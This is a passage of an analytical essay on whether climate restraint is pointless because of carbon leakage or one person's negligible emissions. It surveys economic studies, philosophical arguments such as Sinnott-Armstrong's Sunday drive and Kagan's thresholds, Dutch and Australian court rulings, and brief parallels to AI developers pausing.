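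This leakage did not cancel the cut, because an efficient gas plant emits less than half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal plant. Even if gas plants outside the region had replaced all of the lost coal power, the leakage rate would have been below 50%. Fell and Maniloff called an earlier version of their paper *Beneficial Leakage*. The pooled results are a little less favourable because they also show a small rise in coal power outside the capped states, about 0.05 compared with the overall figure of 0.22. The carbon price was also not the only reason for the switch to gas, and one study in the review attributes more of it to falling gas prices.

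China tested emissions trading in a few regions before introducing a national system. Two studies of these pilots found that regulated companies shifted emissions to sister companies in regions without a carbon price. Other studies found that companies moved investment to unregulated parts of China and abroad. According to Chen and colleagues, these shifts happened within three or four years, at an average carbon price of only about $5 per tonne.

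The Chinese results cast doubt on the idea that leakage is small wherever carbon is cheap. One possible explanation is that energy-inefficient producers pay more under the same carbon price. Moving within a country is also easier than moving across a border. But leakage does not always follow when moving is easy. Companies covered by the regional schemes in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama reduced emissions at their unregulated sites too, apparently because they saved energy everywhere.

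### Why the models predict more

The EU gave away most permits free until 2012, and industries that it considered vulnerable to leakage still received many of theirs free after that. These free permits are the usual explanation for the modest effects on trade. But Kuusi and Wang mention a study by the economist Ulmer that compared industries that barely qualified for free permits with those that barely missed out. Free permits made little difference to their trade. That suggests either that leakage would have been low anyway or that permits were too cheap for getting them free to matter.

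Permits cost around €3 per tonne in 2013, compared with about €80 in January 2022, and most of the European studies use data from before the rise. Low prices make leakage harder to detect, though they don't necessarily mean a low leakage rate. If a policy cuts a region's emissions by 2% and a quarter of that leaks, researchers have to detect an increase equal to 0.5% of the region's emissions, spread over the rest of the world.

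Another limitation is that steelworks and cement plants last for decades, so a study that ends after seven years will miss most decisions about where to build the next ones. But the effect Wang found on imported inputs disappeared after a few years, so leakage does not always grow with time.

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without a carbon price, so they usually compare companies that pay one with similar companies that do not. This comparison cannot detect leakage through cheaper fuel. If European climate policy lowers the world oil price, every company can buy cheaper oil, and the difference between the two groups stays the same. The comparison is also unreliable if companies without a carbon price gain customers from those with one, because the policy has then affected both groups.

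Observed leakage therefore mostly tests the models' predictions about trade and relocation, not their totals. Those predictions seem too high for Europe at the carbon prices of the 2010s. But Chen and colleagues found the clearest response in investment abroad, which many models leave out.

### Did other governments follow?

None of these studies covers how other governments reacted. In theory, those governments might have cut emissions less because Europe was already cutting, or they might have learned from its example.

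The European system was the first large carbon market. Thirty-eight emissions trading systems were operating by 2025, covering about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to figures that Chen and colleagues cite. Wang writes that the European system inspired similar ones around the world, but some governments might have priced carbon without its example. Bulgaria and Romania had little choice about entering the European system in 2007, because they were joining the EU.

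In a 2023 article, *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies*, Manuel Linsenmeier, Adil Mohommad and Gregor Schwerhoff found that a country was more likely to adopt carbon pricing once others had done so. They then simulated how the policy would spread from each country that adopted it. For most countries, the resulting emissions cuts abroad could be larger than the cuts at home, which would mean a leakage rate below −100%.

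That would outweigh any plausible leakage through trade, but it is much less certain. Governments that adopt a policy one after another may be responding to the same events, such as a climate summit or a fall in the price of wind turbines, and statistical controls can account only for the causes that researchers have measured. The simulation's result also depends on how much the later adopters cut emissions, since a government can copy a carbon market but set the price close to zero.

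Solar power is a stronger case because the mechanism is easier to follow. From 2000, German law guaranteed owners of solar panels a price for their electricity well above the market rate for 20 years. Demand from Germany, and later from other countries with similar subsidies, encouraged manufacturers, many of them Chinese, to build larger factories and improve their methods. Panel prices fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s, and countries that had never subsidised solar power could buy the cheaper panels.

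Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed most of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. Todd Gerarden modelled manufacturers' decisions in *Demanding Innovation* and found that subsidies in one country increased the use of solar power in others, because the companies that improved their panels sold them worldwide. Germany was only partly responsible, since Japan and the United States had supported solar power earlier and China supported its own manufacturers. But German consumers paid for panels when they were expensive, and much of the benefit went to people elsewhere.

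Germany influenced other countries by buying a clean alternative until it became cheap, rather than through restraint itself. If it had cut its electricity use by the same amount instead, it would have lowered the price of coal and gas.

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger criticise the common view that free-riding holds back climate policy, with each country waiting for others to bear the cost. If free-riding were the main obstacle, they argue, governments should make their own efforts depend on what others do. They find little sign of this. For example, the EU and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol even after the United States rejected it in 2001. Aklin and Mildenberger think conflicts within countries explain more. Coal companies and their workers lose from climate policy, while other industries gain, and policy depends on which side is stronger.

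The evidence counts against the fear that other governments will cut less because one country cuts more, but it is weaker evidence against free-riding. If each tonne does the same damage however much others emit, a selfish government has no reason to react to other countries' cuts, but it will still cut far less than would be best for the world.

If Aklin and Mildenberger are right about domestic conflict, a country that acts first cannot expect much from setting an example. It can do more by changing who gains and who loses from climate policy in other countries. Cheap solar panels did this by giving companies and customers there a stake in clean energy.

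## Is it wrong to emit if one person's emissions make no difference?

Economists can try to measure how a European carbon price affects world emissions, but nobody could measure how one person affects the climate by skipping a drive. Several philosophers conclude that the drive is not wrong, or at least that the harm of climate change does not make it wrong. Their reasoning, known as the inefficacy argument, is that a harm cannot make an act wrong if the harm would be the same without the act.

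Voiron and Puumala (2025) note that if we judge acts only by their results, it would be wrong *not* to emit when emitting does no harm and is otherwise beneficial.

### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, imagines driving a gas-guzzling sport utility vehicle on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He chose a drive with no other purpose because people who drive to work have an obvious excuse. If even this drive breaks no moral obligation, few personal emissions do. He admits that the drive seems wrong, but he considers the moral principles that might explain why and rejects them all.

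The most obvious principle is that people should not cause harm to others. An act usually causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act, or if the act alone was enough to bring it about. A single car drive meets neither condition, because climate change will happen even if the driver stays at home, and one drive would not change the climate if nobody else emitted anything.

Some acts cause harm without meeting either condition. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with someone locked inside, and a sixth joins in even though three would be enough. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that the sixth person causes harm, because that person intends harm and is doing something unusual, whereas the Sunday driver intends no harm and does what millions of others do. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river already in flood.

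Even that comparison overstates the driver's share. According to Chad Vance's lecture notes, *Against Individual Responsibility*, burning a gallon of petrol is like adding one drop to a flood one metre deep that covers 18 square kilometres. Burning a gallon every week for 50 years would add a little over half a cup.

But intention and unusualness are a weak basis for deciding who causes climate change. In *Don't Join the Joyride*, Skjerve and Lavik (2019) imagine a man who hates humanity and runs a large petrol engine in his garden for an hour every Sunday. His behaviour is unusual and he means to do harm, but it would be absurd to say that he causes climate change and that a driver with the same emissions does not. This objection disputes Sinnott-Armstrong's rule for deciding whom to hold responsible, not the physics or the probabilities.

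The other principles he considers include these:

| Principle | Sinnott-Armstrong's reply |
|---|---|
| Do not make a problem worse | Climate change is worse only if more people or animals suffer, and one drive does not change that. |
| Do not increase the risk of harm | Almost everything people do adds some tiny risk, so this would forbid nearly everything. |
| Do not set a bad example | Few people would copy the driver, and their emissions would also be too small to matter. |
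| Do not do what would be disastrous if everyone did it | It would be disastrous if nobody had children, but anyone may decide not to. |
| Do not join a group whose acts together cause harm | If an airport is so noisy that people miss their flights, one more traveller may still talk. |
| Do not do what the law ought to forbid | Someone who wants higher petrol taxes need not send the government the difference now. |
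| Do not act on a vice | Having fun without harming anyone is not a vice. |

He adds that even runners emit extra carbon dioxide, because they breathe harder. If every extra emission were wrong, people would have to lie as still as possible.

Sinnott-Armstrong allows that staying at home may be morally better than going for a Sunday drive, and that people who regularly waste fuel should perhaps feel ashamed. He also thinks that governments, especially the US government, are morally obliged to limit climate change, and that individuals are obliged to press them to do it. In his view, it is better to enjoy Sunday drives while campaigning to make them illegal than to live simply and stay out of politics.

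But a teaching outline of *It's Not My Fault* points out that the inefficacy argument seems to excuse political inaction too, since one vote or letter hardly ever changes a law. If a tiny chance of doing a lot of good can make voting a duty, a tiny chance of doing a lot of harm might make the drive wrong.

### The expected harm of a drive

An act can be wrong even if it turns out to harm nobody. Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, gives the example of someone who dumps toxic waste near a town. The waste will probably never reach the water supply, but dumping it is still reckless. One can judge how reckless an act is by its expected harm, which is the sum of the badness of each possible result multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is an expected harm of one death.

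If this reply is right, actual harm is not all that counts, and Sinnott-Armstrong is wrong to doubt that a drive increases anyone's risk at all.

In an influential 2011 estimate, John Nolt put the average American's share of the relevant emissions at about one two-billionth, as Kawall explains in *Future Harms and Current Offspring* (2011). If those emissions cause two billion people to suffer or die over the next thousand years, that share is equivalent to the suffering or death of one person. With four billion victims, it would be two people. Cullity objects that Nolt assumed the number of victims without arguing for it.

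Hiller (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, applied the same reasoning to single acts. If Nolt is right, emitting one kilogram of carbon dioxide causes an expected 0.43 hours of serious harm to someone. A 25-mile drive emits 14.1 kilograms, so its expected harm is about six hours, or one ruined afternoon. A life contains roughly 100,000 periods of that length, so the drive is about as bad as a 1 in 100,000 risk of ruining someone's life. Hiller argues that nobody would think it acceptable to leave a person stranded for six hours to take a pleasant drive. Hiller repeats these figures in a later paper, *A "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" for Climate Change?*

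John Broome gave a lower estimate in *Climate Matters* (2012), that the lifetime emissions of someone in a rich country would deprive other people of a little more than six months of healthy life in total. *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (Broome, 2024) gives a newer and very tentative figure for the average American of six or seven years of life if the world does very little about climate change, and about half a year if the response is moderately strong.

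Cullity did his own calculation, starting from published estimates that climate change caused 150,000 deaths in 2000 and 300,000 in 2010. He extended the trend to 1.8°C of warming, which gave 540,000 deaths a year. Because today's emissions will affect temperatures for more than a thousand years, he multiplied by 1,000 to get 540 million deaths. One two-billionth of that is about a quarter of a death. The same method gives about 290 cases in which someone needs emergency help or suffers serious damage to their livelihood.

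Most of Cullity's result comes from the thousand-year period. Over a single century, his method would give only about 0.03 deaths. In 2021, Daniel Bressler estimated 0.29 deaths per American lifetime within about a century, as IFLScience's *The Carbon Emissions Of Three Americans Are Enough To Kill One Person* reports. Bressler's figure equals one death per 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At that rate, Hiller's 25-mile drive has about a 1 in 310,000 chance of killing someone.

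The estimates therefore agree less than they appear to, and the harm from one drive could be several times smaller or larger than Hiller thought. But even Cullity's quarter of a death is a lot to impose on other people for a saving of about $500 a year, which is what he calculated it would cost to offset his emissions. (Offsetting means paying for an equal reduction elsewhere, for example by planting trees.)

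### Thresholds and averages

All these estimates divide the total harm among the people who contributed to it. But the average harm per drive could differ from the harm that one more drive adds, which might be zero.

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan explains why dividing can still give the right answer. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens after every 25 sold. Most purchases make no difference, but a customer who doesn't know how many chickens have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken individually.

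The same reasoning works for thresholds of any size and spacing. Let H(*k*) be the harm if people take *k* drives in total. Then the harm from all *N* drives is the sum of what each one adds:

H(*N*) − H(0) = [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(*N*) − H(*N* − 1)]

If the total harm from *N* drives is positive, at least one drive must add some harm. Drivers who have no idea which of the *N* amounts of harm is theirs should expect to add the average, which is the total divided by *N*. Kagan bases this argument on probabilities and accepts that most drives may do no harm.

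Budolfson argues that people are not required to make sacrifices they know to be futile. He also argues that the average effect can be a bad guide to what one person should expect, partly because real supply chains contain waste and spare stock that absorb small changes in demand. Suppose farms raise chickens in batches of 10,000, and a town always buys between 62,000 and 64,000 a month. The farms raise seven batches whatever any one customer does. On average they raise more than one chicken for each one sold, but a customer who knows these numbers can be sure that buying one fewer will not change how many are raised.

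This objection also concerns the probabilities, and it is correct about the chickens but less convincing about the climate. The customer in the example knows that sales are far from a threshold, whereas drivers don't know this about emissions. Skjerve and Lavik point out that the climate has many thresholds, since different amounts of warming may cause drought in one region, heavier rain in another and floods in Miami or Copenhagen. To be confident that a drive is harmless, the driver would have to know that emissions are far from all of them.

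Julia Nefsky raises a different objection to Kagan, for cases with no exact threshold. Pulling out one hair never seems to make someone bald, but pulling out all of them does. If harm is vague in the same way, there may be no fact about which act caused it, and so no probability that a given person's act did. *Re-defining Sustainability* introduces a chapter in which Howard Nye defends expected harm against this objection and against Bernward Gesang's view that one person's emissions may be physically unable to make a difference that matters. Vagueness is a problem for harms such as discomfort, but many climate harms are deaths, which Cullity notes do not come in degrees.

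In *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), Nefsky questions the moral principle instead. If a candidate wins an election by 60 votes to 41, no single vote decided the result, but it would be odd to say that none of the 60 helped. On Nefsky's account, an act can help bring about an outcome if, at the time of the act, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Someone who drives less can therefore help limit climate change, even if driving more would have left no particular person worse off.

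Nefsky's account explains why there is a reason to drive less, but not how strong that reason is. She sees a similar difficulty for accounts based on expected harm. If the expected harm of one drive is large enough to make the drive wrong, many ordinary activities are wrong too, but if it is too small, people may live as wastefully as they like.

### Emergent harm and unstable weather

In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) again defended the Sunday drive, which they now called "joyguzzling". They argue that climate harm is emergent, meaning that a large quantity of greenhouse gas is harmful although the individual molecules in it are not. Similarly, a puddle of oil is slimy although a single molecule of oil is not. Oil also makes an engine less likely to fail, but they find it implausible that each molecule reduces the risk by a tiny share.

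Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) that a molecule on its own is different from a molecule added to many others. It takes at least 275 water molecules to form the crystal structure of ice. No single molecule is ice, but adding one to a group of 274 can allow ice to form. Similarly, if an engine fails with very little oil and runs with plenty, there must be some amount at which one more molecule prevents the failure.

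Chappell disputes both the physics and the probabilities, and his reply seems to refute the argument from emergence. If the harm depends on how much gas there is, it must depend on at least some of the additions. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong could still say that the expected harm of one drive is too small to create an obligation, but that argument would not rely on emergence.

In *Against Denialism*, Broome (2019) disputes the claim that a drive usually changes nothing. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny disturbances can grow into large differences. Broome therefore expects a Sunday drive to make the world's weather entirely different in a few decades. Typhoons will form at other times and places, and different people will catch cholera. The drive will cause some deaths and prevent others.

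These effects are about as likely to be good as bad, but emissions also warm the planet, which makes harm slightly more likely than benefit. Broome measures this expected harm using the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage from emitting one extra tonne of carbon.

The physics is less settled than Broome suggests. Experts whom Cullity cites say that small disturbances can grow into storms but normally don't. Cullity thinks this makes no moral difference, because what matters is the expected harm, whether emissions do harm by crossing thresholds or by unpredictably rearranging the weather.

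Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, objects that Broome's argument would also make it wrong to breathe more often than necessary. The usual answer is that people breathe out carbon that plants recently took from the air, so breathing adds almost nothing to the total. Bakshi thinks Broome cannot give this answer, because a breath disturbs the weather too. But random disturbances do as much good as harm on average, and only a net addition of greenhouse gas makes harm more likely, so Broome can give the usual answer. The same point applies to Bakshi's complaint that staying at home disturbs the weather just as driving does.

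Bakshi is more persuasive about offsetting, which Broome recommends as a way to avoid harming others. If the weather is as unstable as Broome believes, planting trees after a drive does not restore the weather there would have been, so different people will still die. Offsetting can cancel the expected harm of a drive but cannot ensure that the driver harms nobody, so Broome has to decide which of these morality requires.

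Bakshi also argues that using the social cost of carbon begs the question. One model economists use adds a billion tonnes of carbon, emitted as carbon dioxide, calculates the damage and divides it by a billion. Sinnott-Armstrong can agree that a billion tonnes do harm but deny that one drive does, which returns to the dispute about averages. Broome replies that "only zeros add up to zero", so some of the billion tonnes must do harm, and a driver cannot tell which.

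Mintz-Woo (2019), in *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, asks what grounds anyone has for claiming that individuals do not cause climate harm. Nobody can trace a particular storm to a particular car trip, so nobody can show that the trip didn't cause a storm. That uncertainty makes it hard to insist that car trips are harmless, but it doesn't increase the expected harm.

### Responsibility and joining in

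Cullity accepts that emissions have an expected harm but doubts that this alone makes them wrong. Noise makes aggressive people more likely to become violent, so anyone who adds to the noise in a city slightly increases the risk of an assault. Even so, most of the responsibility for an assault lies with the attacker. Cullity concludes that a person's degree of responsibility for the harm matters, as well as the size of the expected harm and what the person would have to give up to avoid it.

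Cullity gives several reasons why one emitter's responsibility may be small. The emitter adds very little to an existing danger, and people who know of the danger can prepare for it. Governments could remove it, and his estimate would come true only if they kept failing to do so for a thousand years. The poorest people are also the most vulnerable, largely because of injustices that the emitter did not cause. On the other hand, as he noted in *Acts, Omissions, Emissions* (2015), a hurricane has no attacker to take most of the blame. He finds the argument from expected harm inconclusive because there is no obvious way to weigh these considerations against each other.

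He objects to the moral principle. In *Individual Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Climate Change*, Galvin and Harris (2014) also doubt that expected harm can explain why individuals have obligations here, and think appeals to rights fail too.

Cullity instead asks what people are doing together. Someone who rides a bus without paying may harm nobody, but leaving the cost to the other passengers is unfair. Joining in something bad can also be wrong. If a gang beats someone up, the person who guards the door shares the blame, even if no police arrive and someone else would have stood guard instead.

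At first, Cullity could not see how to make this a convincing argument against emitting. Suppose eight people on a beach could save a drowning swimmer by rowing a lifeboat. If seven row, the eighth ought to help. But if nobody else gets in, one person has no duty to row alone in a circle. The world was not acting together to limit emissions, so cutting one's own seemed similar to rowing alone.

One possible answer is that smaller groups may already be dealing with part of the problem. By 2019, Cullity had come to think that an argument about joint action succeeds, and that it is wrong for most well-off people not to offset their emissions. He stresses that a joint effort can be worth joining even if it is not the best one or is not formally organised.

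### When the only benefit is fun

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if even a tiny harm made an act wrong, people would have to give up cooked food and warm water. Skjerve and Lavik reply that a small harm is a reason against an act, which a benefit can outweigh. Cooking has important benefits, while a joyride gives only a pleasure that people could easily get in other ways, such as by going for a walk or driving an electric car. Skjerve and Lavik compare a small harm with no real benefit to pinching someone's finger for no reason, which is wrong even though it hurts for only a second.

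The argument requires only a significant moral reason not to drive and no comparable moral reason to drive, so it does not need an exact estimate of the harm. Sinnott-Armstrong already accepts that staying at home may be morally better. In a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *JoyGuzzling* (2018), he and Kingston say that it may be "optimal or virtuous" to refrain, but they deny that it is required.

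The disagreement is then about the moral principle rather than the climate. Most people believe that some good acts, such as giving away a kidney, are optional, but these usually involve a large sacrifice. It is harder to see why a morally better act should be optional when it involves almost no sacrifice. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong have a stronger case if the moral reason to stay at home is too weak to create an obligation, which again depends on the size of the expected harm.

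Even if the drive is wrong, avoiding it may not be the best use of a person's efforts. Hiller acknowledges that for people who judge acts only by their results, giving money to the world's poor matters much more.

### Small emissions and other people's reactions

Sinnott-Armstrong takes everyone else's emissions as given. He compares one person's drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already flooding, which adds too little to matter. He does not claim that other people will drive more if one person stays at home, so his argument would be just as strong if leakage were zero.

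It is also not enough to claim that others will emit anyway. Emissions add up, so a country that produces a tenth of the world's emissions cannot excuse itself by pointing to the other nine tenths. According to Vance's notes, if the United States were the only country emitting, there would probably still be some climate change. An argument that excuses one driver therefore does not excuse a large country.

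Leakage is a separate reason why restraint might achieve less:

expected harm prevented = (1 − leakage rate) × emissions avoided × expected harm per unit of emissions

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that the emissions avoided are too small to matter, while someone who appeals to leakage argues that other people will burn most of the fuel saved. If 32% of the saving leaks, as Fæhn and colleagues estimated for cuts in Norway's oil use, staying at home instead of driving prevents about four hours of harm rather than Hiller's six. With 100% leakage it would prevent none, however much fuel the driver would have burned. Hiller accepts that driving would then be permissible, at least for people who judge acts by their results, but thinks nobody can be confident that world emissions would stay the same.

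A frontier AI developer cannot use the Sunday driver's excuse, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. In the earlier example, Company A's pause delayed a dangerous capability by six months when Company B kept to its plans. A developer that claims pausing would achieve nothing has to show that its rivals are close behind or would speed up in response.

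## Is restraint still owed if others will use what one gives up?

An emitter or AI developer large enough to matter can still argue that holding back is pointless because others would use whatever it gave up. The standard example is a shared pasture, and fossil fuel companies have made much the same argument in court.

### The herder's excuse

A commons is a resource that many people use, such as a pasture, a fishery or the atmosphere. In 1968, Garrett Hardin described how herders ruin an unregulated pasture and called this the tragedy of the commons. Each herder keeps all the milk and meat from an extra animal, but all the herders share the damage to the grass. *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (Johnson, 2003) gives an example with 100 animals on the pasture. A herder who adds one gains 1 and loses 1/100, so a herder who removes one loses 1 and gains 1/100.

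A herder who grazes fewer animals leaves more grass for the neighbours' animals, so a few careless herders can undo everyone else's restraint. If the herders live off the pasture, those who limit their grazing may go out of business and leave the land to those who don't.

Johnson argues that users of a commons have no duty to cut back alone to a level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same, though many people believe they do. In his view, the only reason to cut back alone is to save the commons, and nobody can reasonably expect to save it that way. He thinks each user's duty is to work for an agreement that covers everyone, such as a law or a treaty, and to keep to it once it exists, even if some others cheat.

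Organising an agreement is less futile than cutting back alone. Everyone can leave the work to someone else, but a neighbour cannot take the benefits of organising as they can take the grass a herder leaves. Organisers can also warn other users, reassure them and propose penalties, while a herder who only cuts back tells the others very little.

Johnson tests his view on a harder case, in which people are throwing pebbles onto a pile that lies on top of an innocent person. No single pebble does any harm, but together they will crush the victim, and nobody can prevent that by holding back alone. A dictator pays people for each pebble they throw, so others will throw any pebble that one person drops. Johnson still does not think the reward excuses throwing, although he sympathises with people who need the money to live. He says this case differs from the pasture mainly because people already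 agree not to contribute to killing the innocent, but have no agreement about how to use a threatened commons.

This explanation is weak. An agreement not to help kill innocent people should cover killing them through the atmosphere as well. The explanation also makes a duty depend on whether people already recognise it, which would have excused slave owners wherever most people accepted slavery.

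Johnson's argument also fits the climate less well than it fits a pasture. He concedes that when one person emits less carbon dioxide, nobody else gains a reason to emit more. Restraint does give others a slight reason by making fuel cheaper, but in the Norwegian estimates this offset only about a third of the cut. He also judges restraint by whether it averts the tragedy, but warming does more damage the further it goes, so restraint can prevent some harm even if it comes nowhere near stopping warming. His argument excludes users big enough to damage the commons on their own, which may include large countries.

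### Integrity and example

Marion Hourdequin objected to Johnson in 2010 on two grounds. The first was integrity, which requires people's private conduct to fit their political positions. Someone who campaigns for strict limits on emissions but flies every weekend seems to lack it. The second was a Confucian view of people as formed by their relationships. If that view is right, the contrast between what is rational for one person and what is rational for the group becomes less sharp.

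Johnson softened his position in *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), accepting that people ought to reduce their own emissions, but only to a limited extent and in support of their main duty to organise collective schemes. His earlier article had already mentioned ways that personal cuts can help. Campaigners may need to make them to convince others they are sincere, and people who try living without a car learn where public transport is most needed.

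In *A Reply to Johnson* (2011), Hourdequin argued that cutting back on one's own communicates something to other people and can make the collective problem easier to solve, because people cooperate more readily when they trust others to do the same. She concluded that society needs moral norms that favour restraint, and that people ought to follow those norms themselves.

By then the two mainly disagreed about how many people follow an example. That is an empirical question, and the effect can be subtracted from leakage. If others take up 60% of what someone gives up, but people elsewhere follow the example and make cuts equal to 20% of that amount, net leakage is 40%.

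Integrity gives a reason for restraint even if leakage is 100%, but it is less clear how much restraint it demands. Someone who wants a rule for everyone can consistently wait for the rule before following it, as long as they really work for it. The same is true of an AI developer that says it would accept a binding pause but keeps training models in the meantime.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, Kahn agrees with Johnson that users of a commons must seek an agreement, but adds another reason. Johnson derives this duty from a general duty to promote the common good, which leaves open how much time and effort each person owes. Kahn argues that people must also take reasonable precautions against harms they would otherwise contribute to. When a harm arises only from many people's combined actions, this means trying to establish a collective solution. Kahn's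 argument gives a large polluter a stronger duty than a bystander, and makes it harder for the polluter to say that it has done enough good elsewhere.

### Taking part in a harm that would happen anyway

This leaves open whether it is wrong to contribute to a harm that one cannot prevent. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland imagine a man, Robinson, living on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people shovel garden waste into the lake, the water rises and Robinson drowns. If it took all 51 loads to flood the island, any one person could have saved him by holding back. But suppose that 40 loads were enough, and that one of the 51, Tom, knew this and knew what the others would do. Robinson would then have drowned whatever Tom did.

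Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined. Calculating expected harm does not help, because Tom knows that his load makes no difference. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help either, since Tom can accept that everyone should be free to add waste when it makes no difference. Some legal theorists would call Tom a contributor because his load, together with 39 others, would have been enough to cause the harm. Barry and Øverland reject this test because it blames too many people. If one stone breaks a window and a second flies through the hole, the second would have been enough to break the window but did not help to break it.

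They propose instead that the strength of Tom's reason to hold back depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely his load is to be among those that cause it. If there are 51 loads and the first 40 flood the island, that probability is 40/51, or about 78%. With 100 loads, it would be 40%.

The reason is weaker than it would be if Robinson's life depended on Tom. Barry and Øverland compare two ways of taking a 1 in 51 chance of killing someone: firing a revolver with 51 chambers and one bullet, and being one of 51 people who each shovel waste into the lake when one load is enough to kill. Only the shot might kill someone who would otherwise have lived.

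Tom may therefore add his load if that is the only way to save another person's life, though he could not if Robinson would otherwise survive. He may not add it just to help a friend tidy her garden. If he adds it to dig up precious stones on his land, he must share the proceeds with Robinson or Robinson's relatives. But if his load was among those that drowned Robinson, he has no claim to the proceeds and also owes compensation.

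The probability matters little for climate change. Greenhouse gases mix in the air, so it makes little sense to ask whose arrived first. The closest parallel is the version in which everyone shovels at the same moment. Barry and Øverland say that all 51 people then contribute to the drowning. Every emitter would likewise be part of the cause, and what an emitter may do would depend mostly on how much it has at stake. Many climate harms are also not overdetermined, because further emissions make them worse.

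In the story, the other 50 people add their waste whatever Tom does, so it is a case of replacement. The excuse that another supplier would step in concerns leakage, so the story needs a small change to test it. Suppose 40 loads are needed to drown Robinson, 39 others add theirs, and a neighbour will add one only if Tom does not. Robinson drowns either way, but if Tom adds his load, it is certainly part of the cause. By Barry and Øverland's reasoning, Tom should hold back unless he has something important at stake. The neighbour's readiness weakens Tom's reason to hold back, though Barry and Øverland do not give a way to calculate by how much.

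### When another supplier steps in

Exporters of coal, oil and gas say that if they left their fuel in the ground, their customers would buy from someone else. Lawyers call this the market substitution argument. To show that restraint would prevent no harm, an exporter has to claim that others would replace all the fuel it withheld. The formula for supply cuts gives that result only if buyers do not react to the price at all, or if other producers will supply any amount without charging more. In the main case for Norwegian oil, others replaced only about 65% of the oil withheld.

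If others make up for 60%, withholding the fuel still prevents 40% of the harm, so 40% of the reason to withhold it remains. Whether that is enough depends partly on what the exporter gives up. Let *H* be the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide, *C* the profit that the exporter loses for each tonne it withholds, and *L* the leakage rate. Restraint prevents more harm than it costs the exporter if

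(1 − *L*) × *H* > *C*, or in other words *L* < 1 − *C* ÷ *H*

Suppose each tonne does $200 of harm and brings $50 of profit. Restraint is then worthwhile at any leakage rate below 75%. At 60%, the exporter prevents $80 of harm for each $50 it gives up, but at 80% it prevents only $40. This test is generous to the exporter, because a competitor earns part of the profit that the exporter loses. It also counts a dollar of the exporter's profit as equal to a dollar of other people's losses. Someone who thinks it is wrong to harm others for money would object even if the profit were larger than the harm.

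Uncertainty about leakage does not remove the reason for restraint either. An exporter that thinks 20% and 100% leakage are equally likely should expect 60%, which is still partial leakage. Partial leakage also leaves a reason for restraint that gains time, such as a pause in AI development.

### What the courts have decided

In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020, compared with 1990. The environmental foundation Urgenda had brought the case. The court rejected the defences that the country's share of world emissions was small and that other countries were not doing their part, because any country could use such arguments to escape its responsibility. It also said that every reduction helps because it leaves more of the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit without exceeding a given level of warming.

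These defences concern smallness and replacement. The state had also warned of leakage through companies moving abroad, but a lower court dismissed that warning in 2018 because the state had not shown that companies would leave.

A New South Wales court considered the substitution argument in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019). A company wanted to open a coal mine near Gloucester and argued that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal elsewhere. Chief Judge Brian Preston found no good evidence that another mine would take its place. He added that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine might have the same impact. He refused permission, partly because of the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community.

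The oil company Shell had more success with the argument. In 2021, a Dutch district court ordered it to reduce its emissions by a net 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. The order included "scope 3" emissions, most of which come from customers who burn the fuel that Shell sells. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order. The judges agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company should reduce them. They noted that if Shell sold gas to a customer that had been burning coal, Shell's scope 3 emissions would rise while the world total might fall.

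They then gave substitution as an additional reason. Shell had produced only about a third of the oil and gas behind its scope 3 emissions, and had bought the rest to resell. The district court had let Shell choose how to comply, so Shell could have resold less. The producers would have kept pumping, and the same customers could have bought the fuel through another trader.

Shell's economic expert pointed to Enron, an energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. Its collapse affected the oil market for only a few months, which suggested that other traders had quickly taken over. Milieudefensie, the Dutch environmental organisation that had sued Shell, replied that Shell is much harder to replace because it also owns tankers, refineries and storage terminals, and finances independent producers. The judges answered that Shell could sell less fuel and still provide these services to the companies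 that sold the fuel instead.

Milieudefensie's experts also cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels. The fall in world consumption would equal 20–60% of the cut in American production, so others would make up for the remaining 40–80%. The Hague Court of Appeal considered this irrelevant because the research concerned a whole country's production, and others can more easily make up for lower sales by one company. It also rejected the suggestion that the order would make other companies more cautious about investing in fossil fuels, calling that effect "too speculative".

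The judges' reasoning is convincing for fuel that Shell only resells, but it does not show that limiting Shell's own production would be pointless. They thought it plausible that the world must limit the supply of fossil fuels as well as the demand for them, and that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty. They did not have to decide whether those investments did, because Milieudefensie had asked for a cut in emissions.

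### Where the rulings conflict

The two Dutch rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Hague Court of Appeal accepted the principle from Urgenda's case that every reduction helps, but doubted that the order against Shell would produce one. A government that cuts its country's emissions can be more confident of having some effect than a trader that stops reselling fuel.

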